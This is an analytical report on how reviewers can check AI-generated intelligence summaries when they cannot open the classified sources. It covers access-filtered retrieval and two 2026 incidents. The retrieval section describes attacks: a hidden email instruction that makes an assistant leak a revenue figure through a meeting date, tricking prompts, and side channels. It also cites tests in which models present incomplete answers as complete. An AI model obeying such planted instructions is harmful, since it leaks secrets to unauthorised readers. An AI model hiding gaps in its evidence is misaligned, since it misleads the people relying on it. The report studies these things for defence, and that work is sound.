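# Verifying AI-generated claims when reviewers cannot see the classified sources

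## Classified access and the three things a reviewer must check

Intelligence agencies and armed forces now use large language models, programs that generate text in response to a request, to search and summarize reports on classified computer networks. An analyst, the drafter, asks the model a question, edits the answer and passes it to a reviewer, who must approve the text or act on it. A reviewer who doubts a sentence would ordinarily open the source document, but on a classified network this is often impossible. Secrecy rules can bar the reviewer from documents that the drafter or the model was allowed to read.

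Officials were acting on summaries of reports they could not see long before language models existed. Language models add a new way for such summaries to go wrong, because they can write fluent claims that appear in none of the reports. Most of the public record on the subject is American, and other countries' rules differ in detail.

### Who may read a classified report

President Barack Obama set the current US classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees classification, noted in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the rules still applied in August 2026. Officials choose among three levels based on the harm they expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

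A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. To read any of it, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a determination that someone requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. So an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on North Korean missiles is not entitled to read Top Secret reports on Venezuelan politics.

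Agencies further restrict especially sensitive intelligence by placing it in compartments, which are open only to people the agency has individually admitted. This material is called sensitive compartmented information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the policy for protecting it in *ICD 703*. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* sets uniform physical and technical requirements for the secure rooms where people handle it. A reviewer therefore cannot open a compartmented report at an ordinary desk, even if admitted to the compartment.

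Special access programs are similar. Each covers a specific class of information and imposes stricter conditions than its classification level would normally require. Only a few senior officials may create one, and they must keep the number of readers "reasonably small". Under the order, an agency head may exclude everyone at the Information Security Oversight Office except its director from the most sensitive programs.

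The reviewer must also check whether the originator, the agency or unit that produced the report, has restricted its distribution. By default, an agency that receives a classified report may pass it to another agency without asking the originator, provided the new readers meet the usual conditions. The originator can override this default by marking the report. The best-known marking is ORCON, short for "originator controlled". Under ODNI's *ICPG 710.1*, it lets the originator keep "knowledge, supervision, and control" of where the report goes. A technical specification from ODNI requires "Persons or NPEs" (non-person entities, such as programs) to obtain permission before they access or distribute such data. A language model therefore needs permission to retrieve an ORCON report, just as an analyst does.

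It is normal for a reviewer to lawfully hold a summary but be barred from its sources. People who summarize classified reports must carry the original markings forward, but the order also requires them, whenever practicable, to write a product that can circulate at the lowest possible level. A drafter who leaves out the details that made a report Top Secret can send a Secret version to many more readers, who get the conclusion but never see the report. This is deliberate and mostly sensible, because it spreads the information while protecting whoever supplied it.

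### Why the networks are separate

Agencies must prevent unauthorized people from accessing classified information on their computer systems. The obvious way to do this is to keep different classification levels on separate networks. A physically separate, or air-gapped, network has its own machines and cables and no connection to anything else. A logically separate network shares some equipment with other networks and uses encryption and access controls to keep the traffic apart. With either kind of separation, someone with an account on a Secret network cannot find a Top Secret report by searching for it.

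The US military sorts these environments by "Impact Level". Level 6 holds information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

Because these environments are separate, a supplier has to install its model in each one. Intelligence analysts could not use the public ChatGPT in a secure compartmented facility in 2024, according to Defense One's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI*. They had to wait for Microsoft to put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped Top Secret cloud, and the security accreditation took 18 months. The separation also limits checking, because a model on a Secret network cannot search Top Secret holdings unless somebody has moved material across. When a drafter moves a paragraph from a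 Top Secret network to a lower one, the reader's machine cannot reach the files the paragraph cites.

The government wants these barriers to hinder AI less. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave defense and intelligence chiefs 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves" (separately protected parts of a network). Such exchanges could give a model access to more reports but would not change anyone's need-to-know, so they could well widen the gap between what a model has processed and what its reviewer may open.

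### How a summary can contain something its documents do not

When a model summarizes retrieved documents, a search program first finds documents that match the user's question and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, choosing each fragment because it is likely to follow, given those passages and the patterns the model learned from a vast body of text in training. Nothing in that procedure compares the finished sentence with the passage. The result is usually a fair paraphrase, but it can also drop a "possibly", attach the date in one report to the place in another, or add a detail that reports of this kind generally contain but this one lacks. Engineers call such errors hallucinations. The model often generates the citation in the same way, so the citation is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. In 2024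 Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI innovation, said that safe use meant making sure users could look at the output and "validate it for accuracy", as Defense One reported, but users can do this only if they can open the documents.

### Support, credibility and completeness

Suppose a model's summary states, "Unit X moved missiles on 3 May," and cites one report. This statement is a model claim, meaning a single statement that can be checked. A reviewer must check three things before relying on it, and the evidence for one is nearly useless for checking the others.

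The simplest check is support, which is whether the cited report contains the claim. A person or program has to compare the sentence with the report's text. Suppose the model writes that Unit X moved missiles on 3 May, but the report says only that trucks from Unit X left their base that day with tarpaulins over the load. The unit and the date match the report, but the model added the missiles. The checker can see this from the report alone, without expertise on the region or an opinion of the source.

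Suppose the report does say explicitly that Unit X moved missiles on 3 May, and the model has summarized it correctly. The agency's source may still have made it up, or heard it third-hand from a driver. Credibility is whether the source is likely to be right, and the report's text seldom settles that. The reviewer would want to know how the source got the information, whether his earlier reports were accurate, and whether he gains by being believed. A satellite photograph of the convoy would help because it does not depend on him. Much of this information is in the originating agency's files, though US sourcing directives require analysts to pass some of it on. A checker who looks only at whether the report supports the model's sentence will miss a fabrication, because a fabricated report can fully support the sentence.

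A sentence can also mislead even when its source is excellent. Suppose a second report, in a compartment that neither the drafter nor the model could access, contains imagery from 4 May showing all the unit's missiles in their shelters. Completeness means that a summary doesn't omit relevant reporting, especially reporting that contradicts it. Checking this requires someone with broader access than the drafter to search everything the government holds on Unit X in early May, because rereading the cited report can't reveal what was left out. Even then, finding no omissions rules them out only in the material that person could see.

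A claim can have any one of these properties without the others. A sentence can be true even if its cited report doesn't support it, perhaps because the information is in a different report and the model attached the wrong number. A well-supported sentence from a reliable source can describe the only one of ten pieces of evidence that fits the conclusion. So a reviewer who hears that a claim "checked out" learns very little without knowing which property was checked.

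### Three reasons the reviewer cannot read the source

The familiar obstacle is lack of permission. The reviewer sees the citation, and perhaps the report's title, but has not been admitted to the compartment, or the originator has not agreed to share the report, or nobody has determined that the reviewer's job requires it. Because the reviewer knows which report to ask for, they can apply for access or ask a colleague who already has access to check it. When an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland makes it necessary, the order also allows an agency head to disclose classified information, including originator-controlled reports, to people who would otherwise be ineligible. The agency must limit the disclosure and tell the originator promptly.

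Not knowing that a report exists is a harder problem, because reviewers cannot request a document they have never heard of. When a member of the public asks for records, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has them if the answer is itself classified. Inside government, a search tool may leave out documents the user is not allowed to see without saying so, and the user then sees the same screen as when a search finds nothing. This barely affects the check for support, since the claim cites its report. It mainly affects completeness, though it can also affect credibility when the hidden report is the one that discredits the source.

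A reviewer with every permission may still be unable to check a source in time. The report may be on another network or in a secure room across town, or the originator may not have replied. In a 2026 opinion article for The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security professionals, the author wrote that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination between agencies, validation of the sourcing or approval of the product. The article argues for reform and offers no measurements, so these times are best read as an insider's impression. The mismatch still seems real, and faster models make it worse because people on a deadline will be tempted to skip a check that takes a day when the draft took ten seconds.

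It is useful to know which obstacle a reviewer faces, because different obstacles need different remedies. A higher clearance won't help a reviewer who has only ten minutes to decide, nor will a faster network if the originator has refused access.

### How far models have spread on classified systems

On 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. The department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network reported that Oracle joined after the first announcement. The release's figure of more than 1.3 million users in five months is for GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work, not for AI used on secret material. Tucker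 (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August.

The AI models used for classified work have been changing quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. That model came from Anthropic, which wanted contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons that the department would not accept. By 10 September, the move to other suppliers was about 90% complete, and Michael expected it to finish by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Reviewers who have spent a year learning one model's typical mistakes may therefore find that knowledge a poor guide to the model behind today's summary. AI may also come to affect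 who can read what. In October, the Pentagon launched a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that Ellis plans to have them on every analytic platform within two years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI that year to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor reported that no human was involved in the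 report, while Defense One said only that AI generated it. This difference matters to a reviewer because a human drafter is the person most likely to have opened the sources.

The public mostly cannot see how well any of this works. In November, after the Pentagon's AI office changed its name on President Trump's orders, outside experts urged it to publish as much as it used to, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had already complained in a 6 July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had released almost nothing about the eight agreements and had offered only the volume of use as evidence of success (Warren 2026). Her last question was what internal testing the department does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on a given task.

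## Two reported failures of AI-assisted intelligence in 2026

Ten weeks after Warren's letter, CNN described a false, AI-assisted intelligence report that had almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship. In a second case from the same war, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, where US target records were years out of date. Members of Congress have cited the two together as AI failures, but the errors occurred at different points, and a check that would have caught the first could easily have missed the second.

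### The report on the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept it.

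CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and one other person said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, in CNN's words as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that a special operations command analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

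Later summaries disagree about who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations command analyst, but CNN wrote that the analyst put the report together and officials found the problem. Other retellings, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), follow CNN but add no independent evidence. The Jerusalem Post probably misread CNN's sentence. If so, it made a small support error of its own, because its summary wrongly connected the analyst, the officials and the discovery, all of which are in the source. Anyone with CNN's text can check this in seconds.

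### What each reader could have checked

The analyst began by asking the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) before it produced its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst was then better placed than anyone to check that conclusion. They already had the manifest material and needed only the other passages the chatbot had drawn on, to see whether any of them identified the cargo as nuclear components. It is not clear whether the chatbot displayed those passages or whether the analyst had permission to open the intercepts, so even the person drafting the intelligence may not have been able to see the sources.

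An answer assembled from several documents is also harder to check than one taken from a single report. Suppose a manifest lists industrial valves, an intercept names the company that ordered them, and a web page reports that the company once supplied a weapons laboratory. All three could be accurate, yet none would contain the claim that the ship is carrying nuclear weapons components. A checker would need all three documents and some knowledge of valves to see how far the claim goes beyond them.

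Something like this may have happened with the Chinese ship. Alternatively, the chatbot may have invented the components or repeated a false statement from one of its sources. In that last case, the failure would be one of credibility, not support. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the conclusion as made up, but the CNN passage that Slashdot quotes only calls the identification inaccurate.

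The type of chatbot is uncertain too. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that it could have been a commercial product or a system built for the government. The article also says the signals intelligence came from government databases, which suggests the chatbot was connected to them, unless the analyst pasted the intercepts in by hand.

The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This second pass could have added errors, so somebody needed to compare the finished text with both the first answer and the sources. People know to be wary of a reply in a chat window, but the new format made the findings look just like all the earlier reports that turned out to be right. Officials apparently learned of the AI's role only when they examined the report closely, so it probably had no prominent label disclosing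 that role. The public record doesn't show whether the report had the numbered source references that US intelligence rules require.

None of these accounts mentions anyone approving the report before it went out, though someone may well have done so. An approver with access to the manifest material and the intercepts could have repeated the analyst's check. Even without that access, an approver could have asked how the analyst knew what the cargo was, and it would have been useful to learn that the claim came from a chatbot.

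Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive. They may have had only the report itself. From its text they could judge whether the claim was plausible, but not whether any document supported it. To check that, they would have needed the intercepts and the manifest material, or a conversation with somebody who had read both. Port records, or another agency's reporting on the same ship, might have independently confirmed or contradicted the claim about the cargo, and searching for such material would also have tested whether the report was complete. Checking was probably harder because the people involved worked in different organizations. Ynet traces the manifest information to Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii, while Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East.

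Schuler writes that the officials who stopped the operation examined the underlying intelligence more closely. If that is right, at least one person could see enough of the source material to expose the error in time. The commanders who started the preparations may not have been able to do the same.

The public accounts do not establish whether the earlier readers lacked access, lacked time or did not look. All three are plausible because agencies often restrict signals intelligence tightly, a moving ship in wartime imposes a deadline, and readers are less likely to question a familiar format. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a separate request that The Straits Times reported.

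The error in the ship report may not have been isolated. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, which gives no number. CNN also found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Pentagon's own principles, as Schuler notes, require military AI to be traceable, and readers of the ship report needed to trace the cargo claim back to its documents. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to a memo that The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN. If each command keeps setting its own checks, people reading another command's report will have little idea how it was checked.

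### The Minab strike

A missile hit a school in late February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws mainly on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the strike killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were likely responsible.

The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become an elementary school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the military's official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old.

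Much of this problem is older than language models. The military built its main target database, MIDB, in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

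It is unclear how much AI contributed to the strike. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not report that AI picked the school. In its account, the warning never arrived, so officials did not override it.

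Commanders could also have caught the error through target vetting, an optional step in US targeting doctrine in which people check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed targets before the operations against Iran, but The Decoder could not establish whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, did not directly address the database's flaws and instead said its analysts' work was thorough.

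At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their worry is easy to understand, since a thousand suggestions in a day is about one every minute and a half. But speed can explain only part of what happened at Minab. The analyst's note had existed since 2019, and a reviewer who spent an extra hour with the official database would still not have found it.

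### A stale record and an invented claim

Suppose a model had written of the Minab site that "this building is an Iranian naval facility" and cited the target database. The claim would have passed a support check, giving false reassurance, because the database did classify the building that way but its record was out of date. In the ship case, if CNN's sources are right and no document identified the cargo as nuclear components, a careful comparison with the documents would have shown that the claim was unsupported.

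A reviewer of the Minab target needed to know how old the evidence was and whether anything newer contradicted it. The age is easier to share, since an image's date usually reveals much less than the image itself. A reviewer who could not see the imagery but knew it was seven years old would have had a good reason to request a new image. To find the contradiction, the reviewer would have had to search the separate tool that held the 2019 note. The Decoder attributes this problem to unconnected systems rather than secrecy rules, so even a commander with every clearance could have missed the note.

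Some targeting experts hope that better connections between systems, and more AI, will reduce such errors. One idea is to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. A reviewer could make this check without access to classified reports. Public maps can also be wrong or out of date, so a mismatch would be a reason to look again and a match would prove little. Adding AI without connecting the databases would help much less, because a model that reads only the old record will repeat the record's error faster.

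### Requests for an investigation

Within days of CNN's story, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defense appropriations panels, asked for investigations into the aborted boarding and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for unrestricted access for inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, a search for other significant AI targeting failures that the government had not disclosed, and more public disclosure of the findings. IANS cautioned that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

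Unrestricted access is the important part of the request because an inspector general who cannot open the intercepts has the same problem the commanders had. To reconstruct the ship report, investigators would need the analyst's questions, the chatbot's answers, the documents the system retrieved, and the computer logs of who opened which files and when. The logs could help them determine whether the earlier readers had access to the sources and whether they tried to use it.

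The senators also wrote that strong professional standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No method of checking can guarantee this, though the demand is understandable when the report in question nearly led to an armed boarding of a Chinese ship. A rule that a named person must compare every consequential claim with its source before the report goes out would be easier to enforce, but even that would not have saved the school in Minab.

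In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited both incidents in a letter to President Trump. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the letter was mainly about Trump's own reported use of a chatbot. Wilkinson puts the number of children killed in Minab at 123. Raskin and Garcia raised the chatbot's role in those deaths only as a possibility, writing that if the military had killed the children on its faulty advice, "we have a right to know that too". They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on subjects including the rules for keeping officials' AI prompts and the responses. The National Archives has told agencies to keep such material when they rely on it to make decisions, but Wilkinson notes that each agency judges for itself when a use counts. If the analyst's command decided that the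 exchange about the ship did not count, the best evidence of what went wrong may already be gone.

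## How access controls decide what the model and the reviewer can read

The public accounts of the Chinese ship do not establish whether the analyst could open the intercepts that the chatbot had used. An agency can settle that question in advance by limiting the search step to documents that a particular user may read. This design, called access-filtered retrieval, is the main technical safeguard against a model passing secrets to the wrong person. It helps a reviewer much less, because the system usually checks the drafter's permissions rather than the reviewer's.

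### From a question to a cited answer

Access control starts when a report enters the collection. Software splits the report into passages and labels each one with who may read it. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a minimal version for NATO clearance levels, in which every document has one level and a set of job roles that may see it. A label for US intelligence would also have to cover compartments and originators' restrictions.

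When a drafter asks a question, the system confirms who is asking and looks up that person's clearance, roles and compartments. It then finds passages close in meaning to the question, usually by turning both into long lists of numbers and comparing them. Closeness in meaning has nothing to do with permission, so the best match may well be a passage the drafter may not read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore set two conditions. For a question q, a user u and a passage d, the system may give d to the model only if

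relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the lowest acceptable relevance score and P is the access rule. The model reads the passages that meet both conditions, writes its answer and attaches citations to them.

Arceo and Narsing tested this on 300 invented documents from finance, engineering and legal departments. They ran 300 searches in which a member of one department looked for another department's material. Without the permission condition, 98% to 100% of these searches returned forbidden passages. With it, none did. The condition also withstood 90 prompts written to trick the system, because the model never received the forbidden passages and so couldn't reveal them. Adding the condition lengthened a search by about 19 milliseconds.

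Giving the model access to everything and telling it to withhold whatever the user may not see is risky. *Contextual Candour* (2026) reports a leakage rate of 46.5% for Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, with instructions alone. The rate was 33.8% when the same model filtered its own answers in a second pass, 10.4% when the stronger GPT-5.1 filtered them, and 6.3% with special training. Newer models would presumably do better, but for Top Secret material even one leak in a hundred answers is far too many.

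Filtering search results can't control what a model has already learned. If an agency trains a model further on its own reports, the model may repeat their contents to anyone, with no citation. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at Microsoft, concludes that only people allowed to read every training document should have access to such a model.

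### Filtering before or after the search

A system can search only the passages the drafter may read, or it can search the whole collection, take the best few matches and then discard the forbidden ones. Filtering after the search is easier to build, but it loses documents that the drafter may read. If the system takes the five best matches and the drafter may read none of them, the result is empty, even if the sixth match was a permitted report that answered the question.

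The problem gets worse as the collection grows. Arceo and Narsing measured the share of relevant, permitted material that appeared in the top five results. With late filtering, that share fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Filtering inside the search kept it at 100%.

Late filtering is also riskier because the search fetches forbidden material before the filter removes it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites a test in which late filtering exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with either kind of filtering. The results probably differ because the test counted forbidden passages that the search fetched, while Arceo and Narsing counted only those that remained after filtering. If the filter fails, nothing else keeps those passages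 from the model, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates late filtering "Insufficient alone". Its example system filters both early and late, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate store. As with the agencies' separate networks, a search of one store misses whatever is in the others.

Even a late filter that never fails can leak information. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied widely used database software that searches all records and then hides the results a user isn't allowed to see. They found that a user could learn about hidden records from how long a search took or how the software scored the visible results. With enough searches, they reconstructed entire hidden records.

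Early filtering depends on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues cite one type of system that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of its labels were wrong, and an agency with decades of older reports could easily have that many errors. Labels also go out of date when policy changes, and every affected passage may then need relabelling.

The published results also deserve some suspicion. In 92% of the papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, the proposed defense improved protection, but researchers almost always tested their own defenses. Only 11 of the 118 papers let an attacker adjust over several queries, and the most popular test collections were public question-and-answer sets with few secrets. The zeros in this literature are good evidence that a correct filter works on correctly labelled documents, but much weaker evidence about a real agency's files.

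### Whose permissions the filter uses

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. A filter that uses only Alice's permissions can feed the model documents that Bob may not read, and their contents can end up in the reply. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob hides an instruction in his email that makes the assistant's draft propose a meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it, but the date encodes a confidential revenue figure of $7 million. Human review fails here because Alice doesn't know what to look for. Bhatt and colleagues want the system to check the permissions of everyone who will receive the text. If a recipient lacks access to a document, the system should either get Alice's explicit consent or leave the document out.

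In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Sibo Liu (2026) worked out the rule in detail for assistants in group conversations. Each stored item has an audience, and the model receives the item only if everyone present belongs to that audience. If the system can't identify somebody, it supplies only public items. If it can't split a summary up by source, the summary's audience includes only people who could read all the sources. In a test on 10,000 simulated conversation histories, none of the 200,000 inputs to the model contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% under ordinary unfiltered search.

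The equivalent for an intelligence report would be to filter documents by the permissions of the drafter, the reviewer and everyone on the distribution list. This is difficult because the system would need the list before the model read anything, and reports often reach more people than their drafters expect. The set of documents that everyone may open also shrinks quickly as the list grows. If five readers may each open 80% of the documents, and their restrictions are independent, all five can open only about 33% (0.8⁵).

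### When the reviewer can open every source

Now suppose the system checks only the drafter's access. The model reads three reports that the drafter is allowed to see and writes a claim that cites all three. The drafter removes the sensitive details and lawfully sends the paragraph to a reviewer with less access. The reviewer can't open the cited reports, even though everyone has followed the rules.

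A simple model helps show how often this will happen. Let S be the set of sources behind a claim, D the set of documents the drafter may read, and R the set the reviewer may read. A claim is fully checkable if S ⊆ R, meaning the reviewer may read all its sources. Filtering by the drafter's permissions guarantees that S ⊆ D, but not that S ⊆ R.

If a reviewer may read 80% of all documents, and access to each document is independent of access to the others, the reviewer can open all three sources for a claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. For a claim with five sources, the probability is 33%. The reviewer could fully check a summary with ten claims, each resting on three sources of its own, about once in 800 times.

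It is a poor assumption that a reviewer's access to one classified document is independent of access to another, because agencies usually grant access by compartment. A reviewer who can open one report in a compartment can generally open the rest, unless an originator has restricted some of them. Suppose an agency divides its documents equally among five compartments and the reviewer has access to four. The reviewer can read 80% of all documents, but the chance of being able to check a three-source claim depends on which compartments its sources come from.

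| Where the three sources come from | Chance that the reviewer can open all three |
|---|---|
| All from one compartment, chosen at random | 80% |
| Each from a compartment chosen at random, repeats allowed | 51% |
| Three different compartments, chosen at random | 40% |
| At least one from the closed compartment | 0% |

The figure is 40% because only four of the ten ways to choose three compartments out of five avoid the closed one. So an analyst who combines different kinds of intelligence, which is normally good practice, may produce claims the reviewer is less able to check.

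Real compartments are uneven, and reports on one subject tend to fall in the same one. A reviewer may be able to check every claim about one country's missiles and none about another's submarines. The documents the reviewer can't open are also likely to be among the most sensitive, and important claims may well rest on them. I would therefore treat the 51% as an illustration and would not rely on any single percentage, including the 80%, to judge a particular claim.

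A reviewer sometimes needs less than full checkability. If each of the three reports contains the whole claim, opening any one of them is enough to confirm support. The chance that the reviewer can open at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, if access to each report is independent. But if each report supplies a different piece of the claim, as in the industrial valves example, the reviewer needs all three. The citations look the same in both cases, so the drafter would have to tell the reviewer which sources are essential to the claim.

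### Silent omission

An agency could make every cited source readable by filtering the model's sources with the reviewer's permissions, or with those of whichever reader has the least access. The model would then receive only sources that this reader could open, so its answers would be less complete.

In the earlier example, a report supports the claim that Unit X moved missiles on 3 May, and satellite images from 4 May contradict it. Suppose the drafter may see the images but the reviewer may not. If the system filters sources by the drafter's permissions, the model can read both and write that the evidence conflicts. The reviewer can check only the report but at least knows about the conflict. If the system filters by the reviewer's permissions, it removes the images. The model then writes that Unit X moved missiles and cites the report, which the reviewer can open, but nobody tells the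 reviewer that anything is missing.

Tallam (2026) calls this problem authorization-limited evidence. *Partial Evidence Bench* tests it with 72 tasks, each containing six invented documents. In one task, the model must advise whether a business deal should go ahead. The documents it may read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex about an uninsured liability would reverse the advice. Important material stays hidden in 58 of the tasks.

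A simple program that answered from the visible documents and never mentioned gaps was misleading on every incomplete task, as its design guaranteed. Real models presented incomplete answers as complete in 0% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. A small Claude model had the worst rate, on business deals, where GPT-4o's rate was about 5%. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more careful. In the business-deal example, the models also had a hint, because one visible document stated that restricted compartments were excluded. If a search tool removes documents without leaving a trace, even an excellent model has no sign that anything is missing.

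Tallam points out that citations can show that a system did not make up its evidence, but not that the evidence was sufficient. The usual scores for search quality don't measure sufficiency either. Sibo Liu's filtered systems found more of the relevant items than unfiltered search did, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. But that score counts only items the audience may see, so a system loses no points for removing a forbidden report that contradicts the answer.

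An agency could let the model use a rewritten version of a sensitive report instead of removing it, but tests have found large losses in usefulness. Liu and colleagues cite a method for anonymizing names and other details that reduced search recall by up to 35%. *SD-RAG* (2026) found that using only document summaries brought a modest gain in privacy and a comparatively large loss of completeness. Blocking direct quotation preserves more usefulness but protects less. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, an output filter stopped all copying of long word sequences, but an attacker who asked three adaptive questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

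*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes three options for a system whose user is permitted to see only part of the material needed to answer a question: refuse, answer from the permitted part and explain the limitation, or ask the user to narrow the question. A drafter with wide access can also run the question twice, once with their own permissions and once with the reviewer's. If the two answers differ in substance, reporting that the reviewer cannot see may well matter to the conclusion. The drafter can then address the conflict before the reviewer relies on the text, although secrecy rules may limit what the drafter can say about it.

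### When a summary is more secret than its sources

Copying the sources' markings onto a summary is sometimes not enough, because the summary can be more sensitive than any of its sources. Suppose one document gives a unit's fuel orders, another lists canceled leave, and a third announces a road closure. None is secret on its own, but together they may reveal the date of an operation. The US classification order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a new connection that meets the standard for classification.

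A filter that examines one document at a time can't detect when a combination of passages needs a smaller audience than any of its parts, because the user is allowed to read every document. The overlap rule for audiences can't detect this either, since it only stops a summary from reaching people who lack access to a source. A model makes such combinations more likely because it can read hundreds of passages and connect them in seconds.

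Engineers have recognized this problem but not solved it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists enforceable rules on aggregation among the requirements for any adequate design, but does not propose a design. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies limits on aggregation as an unmet requirement. For now, a person who knows the subject has to judge whether the finished text is more sensitive than its sources. As a result, a reviewer can be allowed to open every source of a claim but not to read the claim itself.

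### Documents revealed by citations and refusals

A citation can give away a secret even if the reader can't open the cited report. It shows that the report exists, and the report's title or number may reveal its subject or the agency that produced it. An agency can remove such citations before it sends the text out, but then the reviewer doesn't know which report to ask about.

Refusals can also reveal restricted information. If a system answers most questions about a country's ports but declines to discuss one of them, the user learns that there is probably something secret about that port. Larooij (2026), in *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification*, warns that a system may also expose what a restricted collection contains when it searches that collection to ask users what they mean. For example, if it asks whether the user means the spring operation or the autumn one,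 it confirms that there were two. *Beyond Document Retrieval* therefore recommends checking permissions before the system shows a user any list of possible matches.

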